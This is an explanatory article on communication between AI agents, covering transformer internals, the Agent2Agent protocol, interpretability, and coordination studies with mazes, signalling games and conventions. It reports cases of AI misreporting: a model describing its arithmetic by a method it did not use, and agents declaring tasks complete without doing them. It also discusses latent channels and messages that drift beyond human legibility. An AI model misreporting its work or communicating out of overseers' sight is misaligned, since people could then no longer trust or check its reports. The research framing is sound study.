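# How AI systems communicate with one another, and whether common principles govern them

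## What it means for AI systems to communicate and to share principles

Two AI systems communicate when the output of one becomes part of the input of the other. Most current systems are built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as pursuing a goal, often set by a user in plain words, using tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface. Agents now write to each other as well as to people. They hand over tasks, report results and check each other's work, and the sender and the receiver may come from different companies.

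This communication raises a practical question, how well anyone understands what the systems tell each other, and a scientific one, whether systems built by different developers work alike internally. If all models worked alike, a method for reading one model's messages would probably work for the others. Otherwise, each new pair of models may need to be studied separately.

Companies have already agreed on formats for messages between agents. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in April 2025 and that more than 150 organisations now support, defines a message as a set of parts, each containing text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the design assumes the receiving agent is opaque, so the sender has no access to its tools, memory, model or plan. Access is similarly limited within one company's product. An agent that runs on Anthropic's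 language model, Claude, can hand work to a subagent, but according to Anthropic's developer documentation, only the subagent's final message comes back.

### One message, from sender to receiver

Suppose an agent has checked an invoice and is about to write "Hold payment 4417" to a second agent, which makes the payments. The sender's model first processes its whole input, which consists of its instructions, the invoice, and any earlier messages. It splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token.

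These lists then pass through the model's layers, of which a small model has about a dozen. The list that represents a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state. A layer changes it by two additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as follows for the transformer, the design behind most current language models (slightly simplified here):

h′ = h + Attn(h)

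h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the hidden state that enters the layer. Attn (attention) brings in information from other tokens. For every token, the model computes three shorter lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and adds a mixture of their values, giving the most weight to the tokens that match best. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. The MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, then transforms the result. By the last layer, the hidden state at the word "payment" can depend on the supplier's name and on an instruction thousands of words earlier.

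The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new text arrives, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes.

To write, the model turns the final hidden state of the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. It adds that token to its input and repeats the process until the message is complete. If the model gives "Hold" a probability of 0.55 and "Approve" 0.40, then draws "Hold", the receiver gets the same word it would have got at 0.99, with no record of how close the choice was.

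The receiver starts again from the text alone. It splits the message according to its own vocabulary, computes its own hidden states and builds its own KV cache. Even an exact copy of the sender would compute different hidden states, because other text precedes the message in its input. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, calls this route the "language bottleneck" and gives rough figures for it. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), whereas a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. The comparison makes text look worse than it is, because much of that raw capacity may hold nothing useful to the receiver, and a sender can always use more words, for example by adding "but it was a close call" to "Hold payment 4417." Some experimental systems bypass the bottleneck through latent communication, in which one model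 passes hidden states or KV caches to another instead of text.

### Form, meaning and origin

An observer of the invoice message can ask about its form, how the receiver interprets it, or the internal state that produced it. The form is the string of words, which anyone with access to the log can inspect. The receiver's actions show how it interprets the message. For example, one payment agent may freeze the transfer on reading "Hold", while another may move the money to a holding account. Neither the words nor the receiver's reaction reveals the sender's internal state.

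Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model misdescribing how it reached an answer. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it had learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing it. A second agent that relied on the model's reply would have the correct sum but would be misinformed about how the model computed it.

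### What would count as understanding

Someone who understands a message might be able to predict its effect, explain that effect, or translate the message for a person. A method can provide one of these abilities without the others.

Prediction is the easiest to test. An observer reads the message, predicts what the receiver will do, and compares the result with a guess made without the message. Someone with long experience of a payment agent may be able to do this without examining the model's internals.

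An explanation identifies the steps inside the receiver that lead from the message to the action, and a proper test of it interferes with those steps. The Anthropic researchers did this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features (directions or units in the hidden states that respond to one recognisable property) for Texas inside the model. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step. But the work is slow. In 2025 the researchers needed a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of only tens of words, and by their own account the method captured only a fraction of that computation. Exchanges between agents can easily run to thousands of tokens, but in November 2026 Barez and colleagues found that most methods of this kind still trace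 the production of a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise.

Access to a model's internal states does not guarantee better predictions of its behaviour either. Barez and colleagues report an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which agents with tools for reading those states predicted behaviour no better than agents that had only the transcripts.

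A translation restates a message so that a person can tell what the receiving agent will take it to mean. If an informed person can tell this without help, the message is readable. English messages are readable only if the agents use the words as people do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisational boundaries, lists communication that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the possible failures. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts for which people have no description, so some messages may have no faithful translation.

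### Why two models' numbers do not match

It would help if a person who had learned to read one model's hidden states could then read those of any other. Random initialisation makes this difficult. Developers set a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to random values before training adjusts them. The task does not determine which unit ends up with which job. *Convergent Learning* (2015) notes that reordering the units within a layer, and rearranging their outgoing connections to match, produces an equivalent network.

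A toy case with two numbers per word shows the consequence. Model B is model A after a quarter turn.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| lorry | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point the same way. It is 1 when they do and 0 when they are at right angles. The two models arrange "cat", "dog" and "lorry" identically but use different axes. Within each model, "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.8, and "cat" and "lorry" have a cosine of 0. But the cosine between one model's list for a word and the other model's list for the same word is 0 for all three words, so comparing the lists directly would miss the arrangement the models share.

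Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, found something close to this in real networks. They took about 20,000 English words from FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that assign a list of numbers to each word. The average cosine similarity between the two lists for the same word was 0.01. When they instead described each word by its similarity to the same 300 anchor words in each system, the average rose to 0.86. The result shows that two systems can be alike even when their raw numbers look unrelated, but both are much simpler than a language model, so it doesn't show how alike larger models are. Models often also use lists of different lengths. In an illustration by Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, one model encodes "fluffy Persian cat" in 512 numbers and another in 2,048.

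### Alike in behaviour, in representation or in mechanism

The claim that different AI systems follow common principles can therefore mean several things. Two models are alike in behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, including the same mistakes. They are alike in representation if inputs that produce similar hidden states in one model also produce similar hidden states in the other, even if the two models represent them along different axes. They are alike in mechanism if they compute their outputs by the same steps.

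Two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. Suppose two pocket calculators both display 95 for 36 + 59. One adds column by column. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, and carries 1 to add to the 3 and the 5. The other starts at 36 and counts up 59 times. The two give the same answer for every sum, and they may both store numbers as decimal digits, which would make their representations alike too. Disabling the part that holds the carried digit reveals the difference, because the first calculator then displays 85 while the second still displays 95.

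He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, proved a strict version of the point. They built two tiny networks, one with feedback between its units and one in which signals only run forward, that give the same output for every input at the moment of response. Setting the input and reading the output at that moment cannot tell the networks apart, however many trials are run. Recording from a single unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

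They also examined ten training runs of one small language model, Pythia-160m, which differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs once. Each run got 91 to 99% right. To find out which attention heads carried the answer, the researchers copied the outputs of chosen heads from one sentence into the processing of another, and checked whether the model switched to the first sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two runs. Four runs needed two heads, three runs needed three, and in the last run the smallest set the search found had five. The runs may differ less in their algorithm than these counts suggest, since three heads in one run might share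 a step that a single head performs in another.

Networks can also produce the same output while representing it differently internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that generate the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search without a fixed target, and the other from conventional training towards that exact picture. Because these networks compute a colour for each point of an image, the researchers could draw the activity of every inner unit as an image. The network from the open-ended search had largely built the skull from coherent, reusable parts, whereas the conventional one had split the same information into disconnected and tangled pieces. This is one toy domain, and the two networks came from very different procedures, so the comparison shows only that such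 a divergence can happen.

Claims about what models share vary in strength. Weak universality holds that different models learn the same kinds of algorithm, though they may encode them differently. Strong universality holds that their representations converge on one common form.

### Copies, relatives and unrelated models

What we can conclude when two models are similar or communicate successfully depends on how they are related. Copies of a model have the same weights and differ only in their instructions and the text they have been given. Their hidden states use the same axes, and a copy tends to interpret a message as the model that wrote it would. When a copy understands a message, the message may be clear to any reader or only to that model, and a test that pairs a model with itself cannot show which.

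Relatives are models from one developer that share training data and methods, such as the ten Pythia runs, or models derived from the same weights. The second group includes fine-tunes, which have had further training, and pruned models, which have had parts removed. Unrelated models come from different developers and started from separate random weights.

A company's name is an unreliable guide to these relations. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses the arbitrary order of a model's units. It matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. If one model descends from the other, matched units tend to hold the same position in both. If the models started separately, the matches fall in random order. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, the test picked out all 69 related pairs.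 One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after it split from its parent. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B, from the American company Meta.

Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they began with separate starting weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs. When two such models are alike, the cause may be a general principle of how networks learn, or simply that both were trained on the same text.

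## What gets across when models write to each other in ordinary language

Agents mostly write to each other in human language because their models learned from human text. A model from one company can read a message from another company's model without extra training, and so can a person. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) say this makes agents simple to connect and lets people follow the exchange, find faults in it and step in. Liu calls readability the one decisive advantage of text over hidden states. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) treats readability by bystanders as a service that any shared code provides. An auditor who opens the invoice agents' log a month later is one such bystander.

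### The case against human language

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless argue that human language suits agents badly. Let h be the sender's internal state and f the process that turns it into words. Many different states produce the same words, so the receiver cannot work back from the message to h, and can only form an estimate, ĥ. The mismatch arises again at every step t of a conversation, and Zhou and colleagues add it up over all T steps (simplified here to one sender):

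L = Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖², for t = 1 to T

As L grows, they expect agents that began with a common plan to drift apart.

The language bottleneck limits whole messages as well as single tokens. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates that 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 hold at most about 1,100 bits. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) also object that the computation needed to communicate in text rises quickly with the number of agents and messages.

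Zhou and colleagues also blame training, because predicting the next token does not teach a model to keep to a role or to track which agent is responsible for what. Nothing ensures that a model's statements match its actions, either. They cite work by Cemri and colleagues in which agents often described a task as complete without having carried it out.

The formula proves less than it seems to. L measures how far the receiver is from the sender's internal state, but a receiver rarely needs to reproduce that state. The payment agent needs to know which payment to hold, and perhaps why. Between unrelated models, the distance may be meaningless because their hidden states use different axes and often have different numbers of dimensions. The formula also doesn't account for agents clearing up misunderstandings. An agent can ask what its partner meant, and the earlier messages usually remain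 in its input. The agent that reports unfinished work as complete could mislead a partner through any channel.

### What a protocol settles and what it leaves open

Agent2Agent, the protocol for delegating work between agents, shows how far agreed message formats go in removing ambiguity. (The Model Context Protocol, a companion standard, covers an agent's use of tools.) In an example from Ghumare, one agent asks another for a driving route to San Francisco airport. The table compares the main parts of such an exchange with the field definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

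| Part of the exchange | Example | What the standard fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill description, which the client reads first | "Plans driving routes" (invented here) | It must be text | What the agent can really do |
| Message ID | A random code | It must be unique; the sender creates it | Nothing of importance |
| Role | "User" | The message goes from client to server | Nothing of importance |
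| Content of the message | "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls" | Its type: text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data | What the words ask for |
| Task state | "Completed" | It must come from a list of nine | What counts as complete |
| Artifact, the result | A route | It must have at least one part | Whether it answers the request |

The receiver has to decide whether "avoid tolls" rules out every toll road or only expresses a preference, and how long a detour the client would accept. Structured data wouldn't settle this by itself. The sender could replace the sentence with a field called "avoid" and the value "tolls", but the standard accepts arbitrary data there and doesn't define "avoid". Two companies could agree on a definition and publish it as an extension, which the protocol allows, but they would have to foresee the need.

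Only some mistakes trigger an error. If an agent sends a status update before it has created the task, the server rejects the response. But an agent can mark the task "completed" and return a route across a toll bridge without triggering an error, even if the request was to avoid tolls, because every field is valid.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) doubt that better standards can solve this problem. They argue that nobody can specify a protocol in advance for every situation or force agents under separate control to follow one. Agents from different owners will therefore have to work out some of the meaning as they go.

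### Older languages that tried to define meaning

Earlier designers tried to standardise what a message means. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which grew out of a US defence research programme in the late 1980s, gave each message a type, such as "tell" or a query. An agent that sent "tell" with the content "raining" was reporting that "raining" was in its own store of knowledge. According to Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, KQML gave developers no basis for choosing among the types, so most used "tell" for their messages. They put the real meaning in the body, in whatever form suited their own program, and outsiders had no way to know what it meant.

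FIPA-ACL, a language from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defined each message type by the beliefs and intentions of the sender and receiver, including their beliefs about each other. In Arcol, a French agent language that FIPA drew on, an agent could inform another of something only if it believed the thing itself and did not think the other already believed it. An agent that ends a negotiation with "so the price is $5" breaks this rule, because both agents already know the price.

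A more serious problem was that nobody could check compliance from outside. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objected that when independent developers build agents in different ways, there is no uniform way to tell what each agent believes or intends. A seller's agent might announce a price it did not intend to honour, and an inspector might find nothing in its code that could be identified as an intention. Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead, so that quoting a price commits the seller to honour it for a stated period. Anyone who watches the sale can then see whether the seller does.

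The objection still applies to language models. Researchers can now look for something like a belief in a model's hidden states, but they need access to the model, and Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents cooperate without that access. The protocol does not define beliefs. Its task states are public, as Singh wanted, but a sender that reports a task as "completed" commits itself to very little.

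### Two halves of one maze

Davidson and colleagues measured how well agents cope when no format is given. They drew mazes on a 6×6 grid, with symbols for path, wall, start and goal, and made two copies of each. They hid about half the cells on each copy, so that the two together showed the whole maze. Two agents each received one copy and had to agree on every move, one at a time, within 50 turns. They could describe the maze however they liked. A separate model, GPT-4.1, extracted the agreed route from the transcript. The researchers checked that route under many possible coordinate systems, so that unusual notation would not count as a mistake.

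The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that covers six steps of an eight-step route scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, and one that ends further from the goal than it started scores below 0.

The study covered 32 models from ten developers. Each model first worked alone, on 100 mazes per condition. With the whole map, about half the models were nearly perfect. When a single model received both half-maps, about a third of the models did significantly worse, so merely combining the maps was hard for them. Then each model worked with a copy of itself, and each of the two received one half-map. Almost all the models did worse than they had alone. The drop seemed largest for distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model's output.

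A difference in training cannot explain that loss, since the partner had identical weights. One conversation between two copies of Grok-3 shows what else can go wrong. The first copy gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same in either order, so they did not reveal the mismatch. When the second copy reported a wall at (1, 2), it meant the cell below the start. The first took it to mean the cell to the right, which its own map showed as open, but deferred to the second copy. It then accepted a move down, towards the real wall. A person reading the log could easily have missed the error, even while understanding every word.

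Linguists and psychologists use the term "grounding" for making sure that both parties understand the same thing. OpenAI's o3 did a lot of grounding in its first message by stating that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, listing every cell, asking about the cells it couldn't see and giving the order of the coordinates. GPT-4.1-mini opened by describing the cells next to the start and proposed no system. Across a large sample of transcripts, pairs that did more grounding scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for model family and route length.

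Part of the loss may have other causes. A model working alone planned its whole route and could review it before submitting, whereas a pair was committed to each move as soon as both agreed, and a step into a wall ended the game. The instructions also told the agents that they were being timed and should hurry, which may have discouraged a careful opening, although the solo instructions had the same line.

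### Who speaks first

Those rules stay the same when different models are paired. The scores below come from three related OpenAI models. The diagonal shows each model paired with a copy of itself. The 95% margins range from ±0.02 to ±0.06.

| First speaker | Partner: o3 | Partner: GPT-4.1 | Partner: GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

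Together, o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In a sample exchange that GPT-4.1-mini began by suggesting a step to the right, o3 partly copied its style. o3 still proposed coordinates, but it no longer set out the full map and planned only a move or two ahead.

Models from different companies did not necessarily do worse together. xAI's Grok-3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.88 when Grok started and 0.83 when Gemini did. Paired with copies of themselves, Grok scored 0.90 and Gemini 0.76. In one exchange, Gemini said there was a wall at (2, 2). Grok pointed out that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed an open path there, and Gemini rechecked and corrected itself. The formula of Zhou and colleagues leaves out this kind of repair, which worked because the earlier message was still available.

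Still, there are some signs that being from the same family affects how well models work together. GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite do about equally badly with their own copies, scoring 0.39 and 0.36. But when GPT-4.1 opened, it scored 0.50 with GPT-4.1-mini and only 0.35 with Flash-Lite. The odds of any conflict were also about 40% lower between copies than in mixed pairs, though that isn't always an advantage, since the first Grok-3 copy would have done better to argue.

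Davidson and colleagues then tried a remedy they call relay inference, in which a strong model begins the conversation and a weaker one replaces it after two, four, six or eight turns. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini score 0.39, while o3 and GPT-4.1-mini score 0.77 if o3 opens and stays. A single opening message from o3 closed much of that gap. In it, o3 supplied a coordinate system and a starting position, which GPT-4.1-mini could then follow. It could not have passed on the solution, because it had seen only half the map at that point. When two weak models began and o3 joined later, it helped less the longer they had talked.

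The relay is the study's best evidence that language was the problem, because it changes the opening but keeps the maze and the rules the same. It also suggests that the problem can be fixed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of them already scored around 0.9 when paired with copies of themselves.

### What text drops, and whether the receiver needs it

In the maze, the senders had the information but described it badly. Text may also be unable to carry everything a model represents, however well the model writes. Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, tried to measure this loss by comparing text with two internal channels, one that passed full hidden states and one that passed a compressed version. The compression used a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a hidden state as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. To measure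 how much information about a concept survived, Wenzel used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from what the channel carries.

The probe was right 80.4% of the time with text and 99.4% with the compressed internal channel, which was 28 times smaller than the full hidden states. Wenzel also converted internal states into text and back. In the process, 88% of the original features disappeared and different ones appeared.

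Despite these poor figures for text, the internal channel never beat it on actual tasks. It matched text on tasks that involved concepts across languages, and adding the internal features to the text did not help either. Wenzel had set out to show that models know more than they can put into words, but concluded from these results that the lost features mostly encode surface form and matter little to the task.

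*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) separates the information a message contains from the information that changes what the receiver does. A probe measures only the first. Suppose a probe on the invoice agent's hidden states could detect that the invoice was in German. The payment agent doesn't need that information to hold payment 4417. But if it also had to decide whether to call in a person, it would need the information that the sender had nearly written "Approve", which the message "Hold payment 4417" leaves out. Whether the missing 19 percentage points matter therefore depends on what the receiver has to do next.

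Wenzel's tasks may have been too easy to expose a loss, and Wenzel calls for harder ones. Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), receivers answered more questions correctly from another model's converted KV cache than from forwarded text. But *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that agents writing code together did substantially better with text than with hidden states.

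### Fluent partners, wrong program

The maze and Wenzel's tasks have a clear right answer and end quickly. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) let agents talk for much longer, up to 10,000 rounds. One agent, the Designer, made suggestions, and the other, the Programmer, wrote code in C. The whole task was "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci." The researchers formed 12 pairs from seven openly available models. Five pairs each used two copies of the same model, and the other seven combined different models.

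Only DeepSeek-R1 paired with a copy of itself produced a correct program at the start and kept it to the end. Three other pairs started with a correct program and lost it: Qwen3 with DeepSeek-R1 after 3 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 after 21, and two copies of Llama 3.3 after 69. None of the three recovered it, and the remaining eight pairs never produced a correct program. The Designer usually started the drift by bringing up a related topic.

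The usual signs of good teamwork were poor predictors of success. Basu and colleagues measured how much of the Designer's wording reappeared in the Programmer's reply. A pair of Llama 3.2 copies and a pair of Qwen3 copies had high scores that varied from turn to turn, which the researchers interpreted as real engagement. All the C code from these two pairs compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program it could run, but none of it was the program the task asked for. The successful DeepSeek-R1 pair looked much worse. Its agents repeated each other for thousands of rounds, and only about 3% of its turns contained code that compiled, because most consisted of instructions for compiling and running the program. Two copies of Gemma 3 ended by exchanging "Goodbye!" and "Farewell!" without having produced a correct program.

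The study doesn't show that copies of a model understand each other best. Four of the five pairs of copies failed, and the successful pair used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights, while the versions in mixed pairs had 7 or 14 billion. The study also used one loosely worded task, and people could disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Most conversations that run for thousands of rounds after the work is done will decay somehow.

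Still, every agent in these conversations could read its partner's messages, and so could the researchers. A shared language guarantees little beyond that, though it also lets an agent question a message, as Grok-3-mini did. Two agents may mean different cells by "(1, 2)" or have different games in mind, and fluent replies and repeated wording are not evidence that they agree. Better evidence comes from a test where the two interpretations would give different answers. The Grok-3 copies, for example, could have compared a known wall off the diagonal, because swapping row and column would have put it in a different place.

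## How two agents settle what a signal means

In the maze, one copy of Grok-3 wrote positions as (row, column) and the other as (column, row). Either order would have worked if both copies had used it. When several ways of using a signal would work equally well, two agents need a way to settle on the same one. The standard account of how they can do so comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969).

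### Lewis's signalling games

In the simplest of Lewis's games, a sender knows the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts on it. Each state has one right act, and both players want the receiver to choose it. Suppose the sender sees either a cat or a dog and turns a light on or off, and the receiver guesses the animal. The sender has four possible plans, because it can send either signal for either animal, and the receiver has four ways of turning signals into guesses. Only two of the 16 combinations always produce the right guess. In one, "on" means cat and "off" means dog, and in the other the meanings are swapped.

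For Lewis, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if the members follow it, expect each other to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be another regularity that could have served instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many shared regularities, such as eating and sleeping, are not conventions. Greetings are conventions, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) points out that some groups shake hands while others bow, and that either works once a group has settled on it.

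A code fixed in advance can be as arbitrary as a convention. The nine task states of Agent2Agent, for example, could have had other names. But the protocol's designers chose them before any two agents met, and an agent uses them because its program requires it, regardless of what it expects its partner to do. A convention depends on those expectations. If the receiver began to read "on" as "dog", the sender would have a reason to change how it uses the signal too.

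A focal point is an option that stands out to everyone before anyone has used it. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Random choices would match once in 100 tries on average, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100. A focal point can start a convention without any discussion, but it fails if different options stand out to the two players.

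### The price of a misread light

Agents from different developers may have no agreed code or shared history, yet must work together at their first meeting, a task researchers call zero-shot coordination. The usual test compares an agent's score when paired with itself (self-play) with its score when paired with a separately developed agent (cross-play). According to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), a large gap between the two scores shows that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions formed in training. One remedy is Other-Play, a training method that discourages agents from treating interchangeable options differently.

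The game Cat and Dog reduces the problem to one decision. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal but loses 5 points, or end the game for a joint reward of 1. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Bob can also decline to guess, for a reward of 0.5.

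Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it. If Bob guesses, the light is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

When p is 0.5, the light is worth 0, while removing the wall guarantees −5 + 10 = 5. The light is better only when p is above 0.75, and Alice has no reason to be that confident in a stranger.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave this game to current language models, explained how cross-play works and told them to aim for a high cross-play score. Most pairs of models still scored well below 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, which worked well when it played with a copy of itself. In one game, Gemini played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted no inherent reason to prefer either reading, then chose "on" for cat as the usual one. GPT-5.2 called "on" for dog the natural convention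 and guessed accordingly.

The researchers also put each model in the same position 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, took the safe option in both roles. As Alice, they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob, they declined to guess from the light. Both are weaker than the leading models at mathematics and coding.

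The models did poorly when told that their partner was a copy, although they should have done well if each had a settled idea of the natural reading. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but after being told this it did so in about 5% and otherwise turned the light on for either animal. Changes of wording that did not affect the payoffs, such as a red or blue light or a German translation, also shifted the models' choices.

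### Programs that agree only with themselves

Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write a program that plays both roles, then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another. These are the average scores in Cat and Dog:

| Model that wrote the program | Paired with itself | Paired with another program by the same model | Paired with programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
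| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

The middle column shows that programs from the same model don't always share a convention, though it rests on only three pairings per model. Claude's programs each worked in self-play but mostly contradicted one another, whereas Gemini chose the same reading every time. The self-play results alone would suggest that the game was nearly solved.

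Many programs relied on ordering. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", which pairs "on" with cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "off" with cat. Alphabetical order could also change in another language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Extra reasoning had mixed effects. When GPT-5 mini played the game directly, its average fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning made it more likely to assume a shared convention with its partner that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5, a newer and larger model, never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, removed it only 11% of the time at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

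A short set of written principles worked better. The principles told agents to avoid any signalling convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one, and any division of roles that could be reversed. When Hayler and colleagues gave them to Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, every pairing scored exactly 5 in every game. Each pairing played only five games, but without the principles several had averaged 0 or less. Examples of good play from other games did not make the agents as reliable.

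The principles' rule against arbitrary conventions protects agents that meet only once, but it does harm when partners have time to build a useful convention. In a ten-round version with levers instead of animals, a pair that reveals the answer every time scores 50. A pair that tries a signal in the first round gains or loses 10, and both agents learn from the result how the other reads it. If they then keep to one reading, they finish with 100 or 80. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about 96 and GPT-5.2 about 83 when each was paired with a copy of itself. With the principles, both scored 50 because they revealed the answer in every round.

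### Longer games and written conventions

At the end of November 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results from newer models. Each model had up to two hours to write a program, test it against itself and revise it, knowing that the program would later play with one written independently. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, players have to form a convention as they play. Agents trained there by standard self-play scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with agents from separate training runs. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 with copies of themselves and 172 with each other.

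Programs written by different models also worked together, and the best cross-model scores came from pairing Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra. Weaker models did worse. Memory of the benchmark probably doesn't explain the result, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, and the programs also did well in two new ones. But these games last long enough for one program to adjust to the other's behavior. Chirra and colleagues found programs that announced a convention, detected when the partner departed from it and switched to another. The study did not include Cat and Dog, which gives no opportunity for such adjustment.

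The same study tested conventions that players can read about beforehand, in the card game Hanabi. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and a limited supply of hints reveals only a colour or a number. Experienced players therefore treat a hint as meaning more than its literal content. *The Convention Gap* (2026) measures how much more, by comparing the failures that a purely literal reading predicts with the failures that occur:

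gap = (1/N) Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)

Here N is the number of cards played, p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. If a literal reading predicts failure in 40% of plays and only 10% fail, the gap is 30 percentage points. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) reports that the gap rose from under 2 points to nearly 22 in a graded series of AI agents. People still went well beyond all these agents in their use of hints that point to a card other than the one the hint names.

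Without instructions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 out of 25 when paired with a Hanabi program that follows a published set of human conventions. After the model read a description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the Hanabi program scores when paired with itself. Most of the difficulty disappeared once the model had its partner's conventions.

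### Naming shapes that have no name

Agents can also settle meanings through repeated use. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues studied this in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), using tangrams, ambiguous figures built from simple geometric shapes. One player described a figure and the other picked it out of a grid of ten. After each round, the two learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles. Each figure came up five times over 50 rounds. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5.

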